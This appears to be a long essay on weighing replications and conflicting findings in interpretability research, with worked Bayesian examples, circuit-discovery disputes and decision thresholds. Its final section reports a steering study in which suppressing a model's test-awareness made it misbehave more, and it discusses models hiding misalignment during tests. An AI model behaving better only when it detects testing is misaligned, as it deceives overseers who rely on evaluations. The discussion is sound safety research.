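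odds after = odds before × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the replication result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Before seeing any study, the reader gives the claim a probability of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. If the claim is true, each study has a 0.8 probability of a positive result, whatever the other studies find.

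If the claim is false, a positive result can come about in two ways. With probability c = 0.1 there is a shared artefact, which makes every study positive. For instance, the feature might only lengthen replies, while every group uses the same language-model judge, which mistakes length for praise. If there is no artefact, each study still has a probability f = 0.1 of a false positive by chance. The probability that n studies of a false claim all succeed is therefore

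c + (1 − c)fⁿ.

If the claim is false, the probability that one study still gives a positive result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the claim is true, the probability is 0.8. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, so a positive result raises the odds from 3/7 to about 1.8 and confidence from 0.30 to 0.64.

A second success raises confidence in the claim only to 0.72. Two successes have a probability of 0.8² = 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 if it is false. If each study had the same false-positive rate of 0.19 but the errors were independent, the probability of two successes under a false claim would be only 0.19² = 0.036, and confidence would reach 0.88. Readers who know each study's error rate but not whether the errors are shared can't tell which figure applies.

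The second success adds so little because the first may have been due to the artefact. Among false claims that pass one study, 53% (0.1/0.19) pass because of the artefact, and those are certain to pass again. A false claim that has passed once therefore has a 57% chance of passing a second time, compared with 80% for a true claim. The second study's likelihood ratio is only 1.4, a third of the first study's.

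| Results | Probability if true | Probability if false, shared artefact | Confidence | Probability if false, independent errors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Two successes | 0.64 | 0.109 | 0.72 | 0.036 | 0.88 |
| Three successes | 0.512 | 0.101 | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| A success, then a failure | 0.16 | 0.081 | 0.46 | 0.154 | 0.31 |
| Two successes, then a failure | 0.128 | 0.008 | 0.87 | 0.029 | 0.65 |

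### What a failure rules out

If the outside group had found no extra praise, confidence would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.46. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.31, almost back to its starting value.

The failure lowers confidence less in the first case because it also rules out the artefact, which would have made every study positive. The original success must then have been either a real effect or an ordinary chance error, which has a probability of only 0.1. If the studies' errors are independent, the failure gives no added reason to trust the first study.

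After two successes, a failure raises confidence from 0.72 to 0.87. About 92% of the false claims that have succeeded twice did so because of the artefact, and the failure rules out all of them. This result has limited use because it requires an artefact that always produces a positive result. If the artefact did so only 80% of the time, as a true effect does, the same failure would lower confidence from 0.79 to 0.72.

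### When a third success lowers confidence

A third success lowers confidence from 0.72 to 0.69. After two successes, a false claim has a 93% chance of passing again, since the artefact probably produced the first two, while a true claim still has only an 80% chance. Each further success lowers confidence again, and after eleven in a row it is below the reader's initial 0.30.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines whether unanimous support can reduce confidence. According to a news report, the researchers applied the idea to police line-ups and found that as more witnesses agreed, the chance that they were right eventually fell to that of a random guess. A blog post in reply, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, points out that the paper contains no data on line-ups and suggests that its conclusion depends heavily on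 assuming independence. The post accepts that the mathematics is interesting but objects to applying it to a real situation without checking that it fits.

The same objection applies to the flattery example, where the fall in confidence depends on assuming that studies sometimes miss a true effect but the artefact always produces a positive result. If true effects and the artefact both produced positive results 80% of the time, confidence would go from 0.67 after one success to 0.79 and then 0.81. The fall would also disappear if studies tended to miss a true effect together. Suppose the whole experimental design has a 0.2 probability of being unable to detect flattery, and otherwise every study of a true effect succeeds. Confidence would then go from 0.64 to 0.76 and then 0.77.

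Some artefacts in steering experiments are regular enough to produce a success in every replication. *Planning or Improvisation?* had a scoring mistake that counted a line as a success if it only repeated the injected word, and any study that copied the code would keep getting successes. If the true effect is weak and each study is small, an unbroken run of successes should then make readers suspicious. But if a feature makes replies longer, and longer replies only tend to contain more praise, the artefact's results would vary about as much as those of a real flattery effect, so an unbroken run wouldn't be a reason to suspect the artefact. Large samples also remove the problem for the first few replications. In this example, a third success raises confidence as long as each study has more than about a 93% chance of detecting a true effect.

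### Varied evidence and repeated evidence

The gap between 0.72 and 0.88 illustrates the variety-of-evidence thesis, an old idea in the philosophy of science. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* defines it as the view that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, quote Carl Hempel's version from 1966: "the greater the variety, the stronger the resulting support".

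For two successes in the flattery example, the thesis holds whatever the values of c and f. With shared errors, the probability that a false claim passes both studies exceeds the probability with independent errors by

[c + (1 − c)f²] − [c + (1 − c)f]² = c(1 − c)(1 − f)²,

which is never negative. With c and f at 0.1 it is 0.073, the difference between 0.109 and 0.036. A true claim passes both studies with probability 0.64 in either case, so sharing errors can only weaken the evidence.

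Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found that the variety-of-evidence thesis can fail when using the same instrument for both tests also makes agreement more likely if the claim is true. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. For example, a judge might have a 20% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, call any reply flattering 20% of the time. The reply it judges might have an even chance of being flattering.

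- After one positive verdict, the probability that the reply is flattering is 0.69.
- After positive verdicts from two separate judges of this kind, it is 0.84.
- After two positive verdicts from the same judge, it is 0.88.

Asking the same judge again works better than asking a second judge because a judge who guesses at random rarely gives two positive verdicts. The probability that the judge is reliable rises from 0.20 to 0.38 after one positive verdict and to 0.76 after two. A second judge's verdict provides less information about whether the first judge was guessing.

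This case leaves out one step of Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which instruments test a consequence of the hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself. In their example, the consequence holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positive reports then raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80 if they come from one instrument, but only to 0.77 if they come from two.

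A second positive report can lower confidence in a hypothesis when one instrument tests two different consequences of it. In an example from Claveau and Grenier, the instrument has a 0.75 probability of being reliable and, if unreliable, a 0.33 probability of always giving a positive report. The hypothesis starts at 0.50, and each consequence holds with probability 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. One positive report raises the hypothesis to 0.79, but a positive report on the other consequence then lowers it to 0.67. Both consequences rarely hold even if the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports suggest that the instrument is biased towards positive results. The probability of that bias rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report and 0.67 after the second. A second positive report on the original consequence would have left the hypothesis at 0.79.

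### Random and systematic errors

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replies to Bovens and Hartmann that unreliable sources in science seldom give random answers. If an economist computes the same correlation twice from the same data, the second answer will match the first, even if the correlation is useless as evidence about causes. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau thinks a repeat with the same equipment would have met with indifference, because whatever had biased the first measurement would have biased the second.

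He therefore replaces random sources with systematically biased ones. In the judge example, an unreliable judge would now call either every reply flattering or none. Asking the same judge again leaves the probability at 0.69, while a positive verdict from a separate judge still raises it to 0.84. In this model, two independent sources always confirm a hypothesis more than one source used twice.

Whether to repeat a measurement or change the method depends on which error researchers are worried about. If a language-model judge scores the same reply differently each time, repeating the scoring shows how much of it is noise. Repetition doesn't help with a systematic error, such as a bias toward long replies, because the same bias affects every run. Most of the errors that threaten causal feature claims, such as a wrong label, a confound in the texts or a bug in the scoring, are also systematic,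 so Claveau's model is usually the better guide.

The shared artefact in the flattery example is also a systematic bias, but the example differs from Claveau's model because true claims sometimes fail. Osimani and Landes (2021) point out in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long run of agreeing reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true, because the model allows neither systematic bias nor random error in reliable instruments. The flattery example has both, so a third success can count against the claim. Osimani and Landes's model includes random error in reliable instruments and biases that do not operate every time. The variety-of-evidence thesis still fails in their model, but over a considerably smaller range of values than in the earlier models.

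Results on the thesis are mixed for partly independent sources. Claveau found that a little more independence can sometimes reduce confirmation, but only if the sources have less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these exceptions come from an inconsistent measure of partial independence, and they disappear with his proposed measure. Landes (2018), in *Variety of Evidence*, used a measure of variety based on entropy and found that the thesis held in many models but not all.

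Claveau and Grenier then allowed the tested consequences to vary as well as the sources, and found exceptions even when the sources were probably reliable. Making the consequences slightly more diverse failed to increase confirmation in about 28% of the combinations of values they examined. They warn against reading such percentages as the chance of meeting an exception in practice, since some combinations may be much more common than others. They conclude that the thesis still holds as a rule of thumb. That seems right for interpretability too, but a new test is better than an old one only if a true claim would probably pass it.

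### One number for several claims

All these calculations treat a finding as a single claim, but a replication may be relevant to only one of its component claims. For example, finding the valence axis again in open models is evidence about what emotion vectors represent, but hardly any evidence about how models use them.

Suppose that a reader gives the content claim a probability of 0.50. The reader thinks that the model uses the vectors with probability 0.30 if the content claim is true and 0.20 if it is false, which makes 0.25 overall. An outside group then recovers the geometry, a result with a probability of 0.9 if the content claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so confidence in content rises to 0.75. Confidence in use becomes

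0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.275,

an increase of only 0.025. The two are linked only through content, so no number of further geometry studies can raise confidence in use above 0.30.

A reader who tracks only the probability that both claims are true will see it rise by half, from 0.15 to 0.225, and may take this as progress on the whole finding. The reader also can't tell from this figure which experiment to run next. In the original case, the most valuable experiment would be an ablation. But the figure would also be 0.225 if the content claim had a probability of 0.30 and use had a probability of 0.75 given content. It would then be most valuable to test what activates the vectors, perhaps with texts that separate the emotion from what usually accompanies it.

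### Using the size of the effect

Sorting studies into successes and failures discards information. Suppose the laboratory's chatbot is known to praise half of all bad poems without steering, and in the original study it praised 16 out of 20 with the feature turned up. In the replication it praises 14 out of 20. If steering did nothing, the chatbot would praise at least 14 in 5.8% of such replications, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Many readers would call this a failed replication, although the result is close to the original.

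A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for hypotheses that may allow a range of values. In a replication Bayes factor, one hypothesis takes its prediction from the original study and the other is that there is no effect. If θ is the rate of praise under steering and the replication gets k flattering replies out of 20, the factor is

∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)²⁰⁻ᵏ p(θ | original) dθ / 0.5²⁰.

Here p(θ | original) is the probability distribution over possible rates θ after the original study. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, a result of 16 out of 20 gives a distribution with a mean of 77%.

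| Flattering replies in the replication | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 34 |
| 14 of 20 | 3.1 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.47 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.11 |

The "failed" replication with 14 flattering replies favours the original finding by about three to one. A result of 12 flattering replies counts against the finding by only about two to one, so a group that got this result would do better to collect more poems than to announce a failure.

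This Bayes factor compares a real effect with no effect, and leaves out the possibility of a shared artefact. If an artefact produces as much apparent flattery as a real effect would, it predicts 16 out of 20 equally well. In the worked example, a false claim that had passed one study had a 53% chance of owing its success to the artefact. Taking this into account changes the factor of 34 to

34 / (0.53 × 34 + 0.47) ≈ 1.8.

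Collecting more poems could not raise the likelihood ratio above 1/0.53, or about 1.9, so confidence after the second study would stay below about 0.77.

### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows the probability that a steering study has a shared artefact, and the prior of 0.30 is also a guess. The calculated results may therefore be no more reliable than these guesses. The best way to check is to change the guesses and see which conclusions remain. The table varies c and keeps the other inputs fixed.

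| Probability of an artefact, c | One success | Two successes | Three successes | Two successes, independent errors | A success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Two successes always raise confidence less when the studies may share an artefact than when their errors are independent, and a failed replication always lowers it less. This is because the possibility of a shared artefact raises the probability that a false claim passes both studies by c(1 − c)(1 − f)², and lowers the probability that it passes the first and fails the second by the same amount.

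The point at which further success starts to lower confidence varies much more with c. It is the fourth success when c is 0.02 and the second when c is 0.30. When c is 0.30, a failure after one success even raises confidence slightly. Relying on these reversals requires good reasons for the value of c and for thinking that the artefact always produces a success.

A reader's prior affects how confident they end up, but not whether a result raises or lowers their confidence, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. With c back at 0.10, two successes bring a reader who started at 0.10 to 0.39 and one who started at 0.50 to 0.85. Readers who agree on the strength of the evidence may therefore still disagree about whether to believe the claim.

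Data from a whole field can also constrain the guesses. If a share π of the claims that researchers test are true, the share of true claims among those with n successes out of n is

π × 0.8ⁿ / [π × 0.8ⁿ + (1 − π)(c + (1 − c)fⁿ)].

This is the same calculation as before, with the prior replaced by a proportion. The inputs also imply how often a claim that has passed one study should pass another. With c and f at 0.1, the rate would be at least 57% even if every claim in the field were false, because the artefact would make so many of them pass again. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated well under half of them. These inputs would therefore be wrong for psychology, where such artefacts must be rarer or less likely to survive a change of laboratory.

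Nosek and Errington report a 47% replication rate for the social and behavioural sciences. If there were no artefacts and the other inputs stayed the same, that rate would imply that about 12% of tested claims were true. This figure would be a poor guide to steering experiments, which have different errors. Interpretability researchers would have a better starting point if they measured how often steering results replicate.

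Until then, a study that avoids the artefact can raise confidence more than another repeat of the same experiment. As long as all the studies could share the artefact, successes can't multiply the odds by more than 0.8/c, which is 8 when c is 0.10. A sceptic who starts at 0.10 therefore can't reach 0.50, however many groups repeat the experiment with the same judge. Suppose instead that, after two successes, a third group uses human raters and compares replies of equal length, so that the artefact can't affect its result. If the chance of a false positive is still 0.1, a success in this study raises the sceptic's confidence from 0.39 to 0.84.

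## When competent analyses disagree

Bayes' rule is easy to apply when each study either finds an effect or does not, but harder when two careful groups report contradictory findings about the same network. For example, one group might trace a chatbot's flattery to a feature in layer 20, while another traces it to a few attention heads in layer 12.

One of the groups may have made an error in its code or in what it inferred from its results. Both may have worked correctly but reached different answers because the result depends on analysis choices that a competent researcher could make either way. Or the chatbot may have two mechanisms for flattery, and each group correctly described one of them.

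The groups can try to tell these apart in four steps:

1. Each group writes down exactly what it measured. If they measured different things, the results may not conflict at all.
2. Each group checks the other's code and runs its own analysis on the other's model and data. If a result disappears once someone corrects a mistake, it was an error.
3. Both groups repeat their analyses with every combination of settings that they consider defensible. If the conclusion changes with the settings, the conflict may come from those choices.
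4. If both results survive, the groups look for an experiment whose outcome the two explanations predict differently. A failed prediction counts against the explanation that made it. If both explanations keep passing, the groups should ask whether one description can include them both.

### Two explanations of one small network

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns networks small enough for researchers to inspect every weight. The networks learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network is given two shuffles and has to name the one that has their combined effect. Mathematicians call such a collection of operations a group, and this task is called group multiplication.

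Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network solves the task by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers that can describe movements such as rotations. On a clock, for example, their algorithm adds 3 and 4 by turning the hand forward 3 hours and then 4. It tests each candidate answer by turning the hand back that many hours, and the score is twice the cosine of the angle that remains. The answer 7 leaves no angle and scores 2, the highest possible. The answer 8 leaves 30 degrees and scores 1.73, and the answer 1 leaves 180 degrees and scores −2. Shuffles work in the same way but need larger matrices.

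Chughtai and colleagues measured how well this algorithm predicted the network's outputs and weights. The scores from two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. The weights that encode the input shuffles could have occupied 120 dimensions but occupied only 17, the number these two sets of matrices require. When the researchers removed the parts their algorithm needed, the network stopped working.

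Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network sorts shuffles into classes called cosets. Suppose a neuron checks whether card 1 ends up in place 5. This happens exactly when the first shuffle sends card 1 to the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 5. The neuron assigns the first shuffle 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether card 1 goes to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It assigns the second shuffle a number for the place whose card moves to place 5, using the same scale with the signs reversed. If both places are 2, the numbers are 2 and −2, which cancel. If the places are 2 and 4, the numbers are 2 and 2, so the neuron activates and rules out every answer that puts card 1 in place 5. Enough neurons of this kind rule out all but one answer.

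Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's value varied within a class of shuffles. For more than 99% of neurons in 228 networks, sorting the shuffles into classes reduced the variation, usually to almost nothing. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five cards.

They also tested a change to the neurons. A standard neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative, so it misses half of the cases in which the two numbers fail to cancel. If cancellation is what matters, a neuron that outputs the absolute value of the sum should do better. With this change, the network's average loss (a measure of error) fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account had given no reason to expect.

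Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices fitted their own account equally well. For example, the outputs of a network that counts the classes two shuffles share would also correlate with the matrix scores. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

### How a third group combined them

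Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. The reason is easiest to see with four cards. Each card corresponds to a corner of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. A matrix describes each of these movements. A neuron registers how far along a fixed line one particular corner lands. That number is a combination of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also the same for every shuffle that sends the corner to the same place, as Stander and colleagues observed. For five cards, the shape is the four-dimensional equivalent of a tetrahedron.

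Wu and colleagues could then say how the neurons work together, which neither earlier paper had fully explained. Let x and y be the two shuffles, z a candidate answer, and R the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which moves nothing if z is correct. One group of neurons gives z the score

−Σ (b · Rb′) × max(0, a · b − a · b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners b and b′, and a is the fixed line. With three cards the shape is a triangle, and b · b′ is 1 for a corner with itself and −½ for two different corners. If z is correct, each pair of different corners adds half its weight to the score, and a corner paired with itself has a weight of zero. If z is wrong, R moves some corners onto others, and those pairs subtract their full weight instead. For almost any line a, the correct answer therefore scores highest.

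Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into programs that read a network's weights and calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation lets the program skip most of the work of trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. If the explanation leaves too much out, the guarantee falls to zero. The program based on classes guaranteed 0% for all 100 networks. The one based on the combined explanation took about a third as long as trying every pair. It guaranteed 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. In 45 of the 100, the researchers could see that the network departed from their explanation.

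A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have used needlessly pessimistic assumptions, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The combined explanation also has support from its ability to explain something the matrix account did not, which is why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The common set needs a shape with 5 corners and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

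Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the class account cannot describe, and the results were qualitatively similar. The interventions therefore provide little evidence for that account. An intervention can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different results, and researchers may not know whether they do until someone has worked out the rival explanation in detail.

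Both original groups described individual neurons correctly but were wrong to infer the whole algorithm from those neurons' properties. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two papers as partly correct but incomparable because of their methods. "Incomparable" seems too strong, since Wu and colleagues looked for both patterns in the same networks and found that they fit together. But the combined explanation covers only half of the networks, so the dispute is not settled for the rest.

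### One task analysed thousands of ways

In the shuffle dispute, each group reported one explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often an explanation changes when a single researcher varies the analysis. Mahale tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to" with the right name. Software searched the model's 32,491 connections for the circuit that performs the task.

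Mahale varied seven choices: the score used to find important connections, the method of disabling them, the source of replacement activations, the measure of success, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. One of the scores crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse". Mahale designed these statements to resemble what a company might file with a regulator.

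The flip rate is the probability that two analyses chosen at random produce different statements. Suppose that five analysts study a model, and three attribute a behaviour to early layers while two attribute it to late layers. They form ten pairs, and six of these contain one analyst from each side, so the flip rate is 60%. In general, if N analyses produce each statement c a total of n꜀ times, the rate is

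1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

For the five analysts, the rate is 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, or 60%. With many analyses and nine possible statements, as in Mahale's study, the rate cannot exceed about 89%.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The largest share of the analyses, 41.1%, attributed the task to a large circuit concentrated in early layers, and the next largest, 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either. Using the same measure of success throughout was the most effective single restriction, but it reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%.

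### How much comes from circuit size

These figures partly reflect the range of circuit sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can share at most 0.1% of their combined connections, even if the larger contains the smaller. Such pairs make up 18% of the pairs in the study. The statement also mentions size, so two analyses can disagree because one kept more connections, even if they agree about where the important ones are.

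Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, which lowered the flip rate to 57.3%. Mahale then compared only circuits with the same number of connections, and these analyses still disagreed 27.1% of the time on whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most.

Even this figure combines very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always produced the same statement, while the flip rate at smaller sizes was between 34% and 58%. More than half of the pairs in the calculation were circuits with 10 connections. The smallest circuits got the right answer about 51% of the time, roughly chance for a choice between two names. A researcher who required a circuit to perform the task well would have rejected them, so the study may overstate how much careful analysts would disagree.

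Mahale compared discovered circuits with random ones of the same size, again without size in the statement. The random circuits had a flip rate of 38.2%, against 27.1% for the discovered ones. So the search finds something about the model, although the advantage is modest and holds only up to 200 connections. Large random circuits agree with one another more than discovered ones do, but only because they touch every part of the model and so always produce the same statement.

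Mahale tested whether the circuits are different parts of one mechanism that do the same job, as a defender of circuit discovery might argue, by checking which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, barely more than their accuracy alone would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Circuits that succeed on different examples are not equally good descriptions of one computation, so the conflict seems to come mainly from the choices made in the analysis rather than from several correct explanations.

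The study covers one model and one task, relies on one software library and has one author. Mahale has registered a repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) provide some independent support in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They tested the same family of search methods on three tasks and three model architectures. These methods estimate how much each connection affects the output and keep the ones with the largest effects. The circuits often changed substantially, both when the researchers drew a new sample of prompts (a test of variance) and when they changed the analysis (a test of robustness).

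The seed determined which prompts Mahale's analysis used, yet fixing it lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. This result and the finding about variance can both be correct, because Méloux and colleagues compared the connections themselves, while Mahale compared broad statements about them. Fixing the seed also does little if six other choices continue to vary.

### From circuits to steered features

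None of Mahale's percentages apply directly to steering. A circuit search involves thousands of decisions about which connections to include, and each depends on the settings. In a steering experiment, researchers have already chosen the direction, and two groups that add it with the same settings should get the same text apart from random sampling. The claim about steering's effect is therefore less exposed to disagreement between analyses than a claim about which components make up a circuit.

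The choices matter more when researchers select a feature and decide what it means. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) searched for rephrasings of sentences that changed the active features as much as possible, using SAEs and transcoders for five families of open models. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after the change (1 means identical sets) averaged 0.37 to 0.79 across layers, depending on the model and dictionary. When they rephrased the whole sentence, it averaged 0.13 to 0.54.

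Some of this instability comes from the model, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also did not steer with any of the features, so their results are about which features a researcher would notice, not what those features do. Still, a researcher who picks the most active feature on a few sentences about flattery might pick a different one if the sentences were worded differently.

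A group running a steering study could measure how sensitive its result is to analysis choices, as Mahale did. Three layers, three strengths, two sets of texts for finding the direction and two judges give 36 combinations. The group could run them all and report how many show a larger effect than matched controls. That would be more informative than one combination with a very small p-value, because the p-value does not reflect how the other 35 would have turned out.

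Such choices also matter in neuroscience, where different people make them. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported on 70 teams that analysed the same brain scans to answer the same questions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, the teams' results differed. This test is more realistic than Mahale's in one respect, because Mahale counted every combination of settings equally. Real analysts tend to use familiar defaults, so they may agree more often, but they can also make choices that no library offers, which may make them agree less often.

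### When several explanations fit

Better analysis will not remove a conflict if the model contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both detect requests for feedback and either is enough to produce praise, like the interchangeable components in the earlier patching example. One group silences B, sees no change and reports that A is the circuit. Another group silences A, also sees no change and reports B. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly and contains nothing unnecessary, so both pass the usual tests. The complete description includes both neurons but fails the test for unnecessary parts, because removing either neuron alone makes no difference.

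*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations. Steering vectors that have the same measured effect are an example of underspecification. Restricting the candidates in advance, as SAEs do, helps with underspecification, but overdetermination requires more varied interventions. Silencing A and B together would stop the praise and show that each had compensated when only the other was silenced. But GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks form 12,090 pairs to test, and a backup mechanism might involve three or more components.

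Researchers can search more thoroughly in toy networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did so in 2025 and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. Many explanations remained even after the researchers required a circuit to reproduce the behaviour and contain nothing unnecessary. Researchers cannot always choose the simplest explanation either, since A and B in the example are equally simple. The paper recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, rather than whichever one their method returned.

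A model's weights determine exactly one computation, but more than one explanation of it can be true, because a useful explanation leaves out most of the computation and two explanations can leave out different parts. A realist about mechanisms could object that only one explanation is true, but would still need evidence that singles out their preferred one. In the praise example, they could get it by silencing both neurons, and the result would show that neither group had found the only mechanism.

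### What a failed replication should change

Suppose again that a reader gave a causal claim a probability of 0.30 before any study and 0.64 after one success. A second group then reports a failure.

If the failure came from a bug in the second group's code, confidence should stay at 0.64. If the bug was in the original study, that study no longer counts and confidence returns to 0.30. The second group's result then lowers it to about 0.10, assuming as before that a sound study detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 19% of the time. A reader who thinks the two groups are equally likely to have made the mistake should have a confidence of about 0.37. Checking the code is more useful than running a third study because it can move confidence most of the way to 0.64 or 0.10.

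If a result depends on the choice of analysis, the reader should first check how often it appears across the defensible choices. If the flattery feature outperforms its controls in 33 of the 36 combinations, a failure in one of the other three is only weak evidence against the claim, though it does show where the effect stops. If the feature outperforms its controls in only 12, a failure is unsurprising, and the reader should lower confidence in the general claim and keep only a narrower one, such as that the feature increases praise at one layer and with one judge. Even that narrower claim needs to be tested on new prompts if the original group chose its settings after seeing the results.

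If the model has several mechanisms that cause praise, another group's finding B instead of A should hardly change the reader's confidence that A can produce praise. But it should make the reader much less confident that A is the only mechanism and that removing it would stop the behaviour. If a developer deleted A to stop the chatbot flattering people, it would still praise bad poems because of B.

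## When to rely on a result from a single laboratory

A developer that is 64% confident that component A causes flattery has good reason to spend another week testing A, since a mistake would only waste a week. The same evidence is not enough to justify deleting A and telling customers that the chatbot has stopped flattering them, since a mistake would mislead every customer.

### Believing and acting

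Let p be the probability that a claim is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting pays on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L).

If a week of tests counts as a loss of 1 and finding the real cause early as a gain of 9, the confidence threshold for running the tests is 0.1. If an earlier release counts as a gain of 1 and releasing a chatbot that still flatters people as a loss of 19, the threshold for releasing early is 0.95. In the worked example with a possible shared artefact, repeating the same experiment never raised confidence above 0.72, which is well above the threshold for running the tests but well below the threshold for releasing early.

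Philosophers of science call a stronger version of this idea the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a general claim, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough. How good it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so accepting a claim involves a value judgement as well as evidence.

Critics object that this lets values into science. A company that wants to release a model could accept weak evidence because it thinks errors do little harm, and an opponent of the company could reject strong evidence because they think errors are disastrous. The critics think scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Defenders reply that scientists make value judgements before they have a probability. For example, a group that discards incoherent replies has to decide how strict to be, since a strict rule may throw out real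 flattery and a lenient one may count garbled text as praise.

The critics are right that the harm an error would cause does not affect how likely a claim is to be true, but researchers cannot keep values out of experimental design altogether, as the defenders point out. A reasonable compromise is for researchers to publish the evidence for each component claim along with the choices they made, and for whoever acts on that evidence to state how probable a claim must be before they rely on it. This is hard to arrange when a developer studies its own model, because the same company estimates the probability, sets the threshold and profits from the release, while other people would bear much of the harm from an error.

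### One steering result, two uses

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected customers access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its testing, includes a steering result that could serve either purpose. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so the researchers took an early version, subtracted directions linked to tests and monitoring, and reran their behavioural tests. They made one of these directions by comparing prompts in which an agent realizes it is being tested with matched prompts in which it does not. As controls, they steered with directions made the same way from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

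When the researchers suppressed the test-related directions, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, mainly by helping people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

This result is good enough to justify further tests. It suggests that testers should rewrite their misuse scenarios so that a model can't easily recognize them. If the directions turn out to represent something else, such as general caution, the testers will have lost some time but will still have better scenarios.

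Anthropic also uses the steering result in a safety argument. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether Mythos Preview might contribute to serious harm by acting on its own, and concludes that the risk is very low, though higher than for earlier models. The steering result is relevant to one worry, that the model might hide bad intentions whenever it recognizes a test.

1. If the model hid serious misalignment during tests, suppressing its awareness of tests would reveal it.
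2. Steering suppressed this awareness.
3. Steering revealed no serious misalignment.
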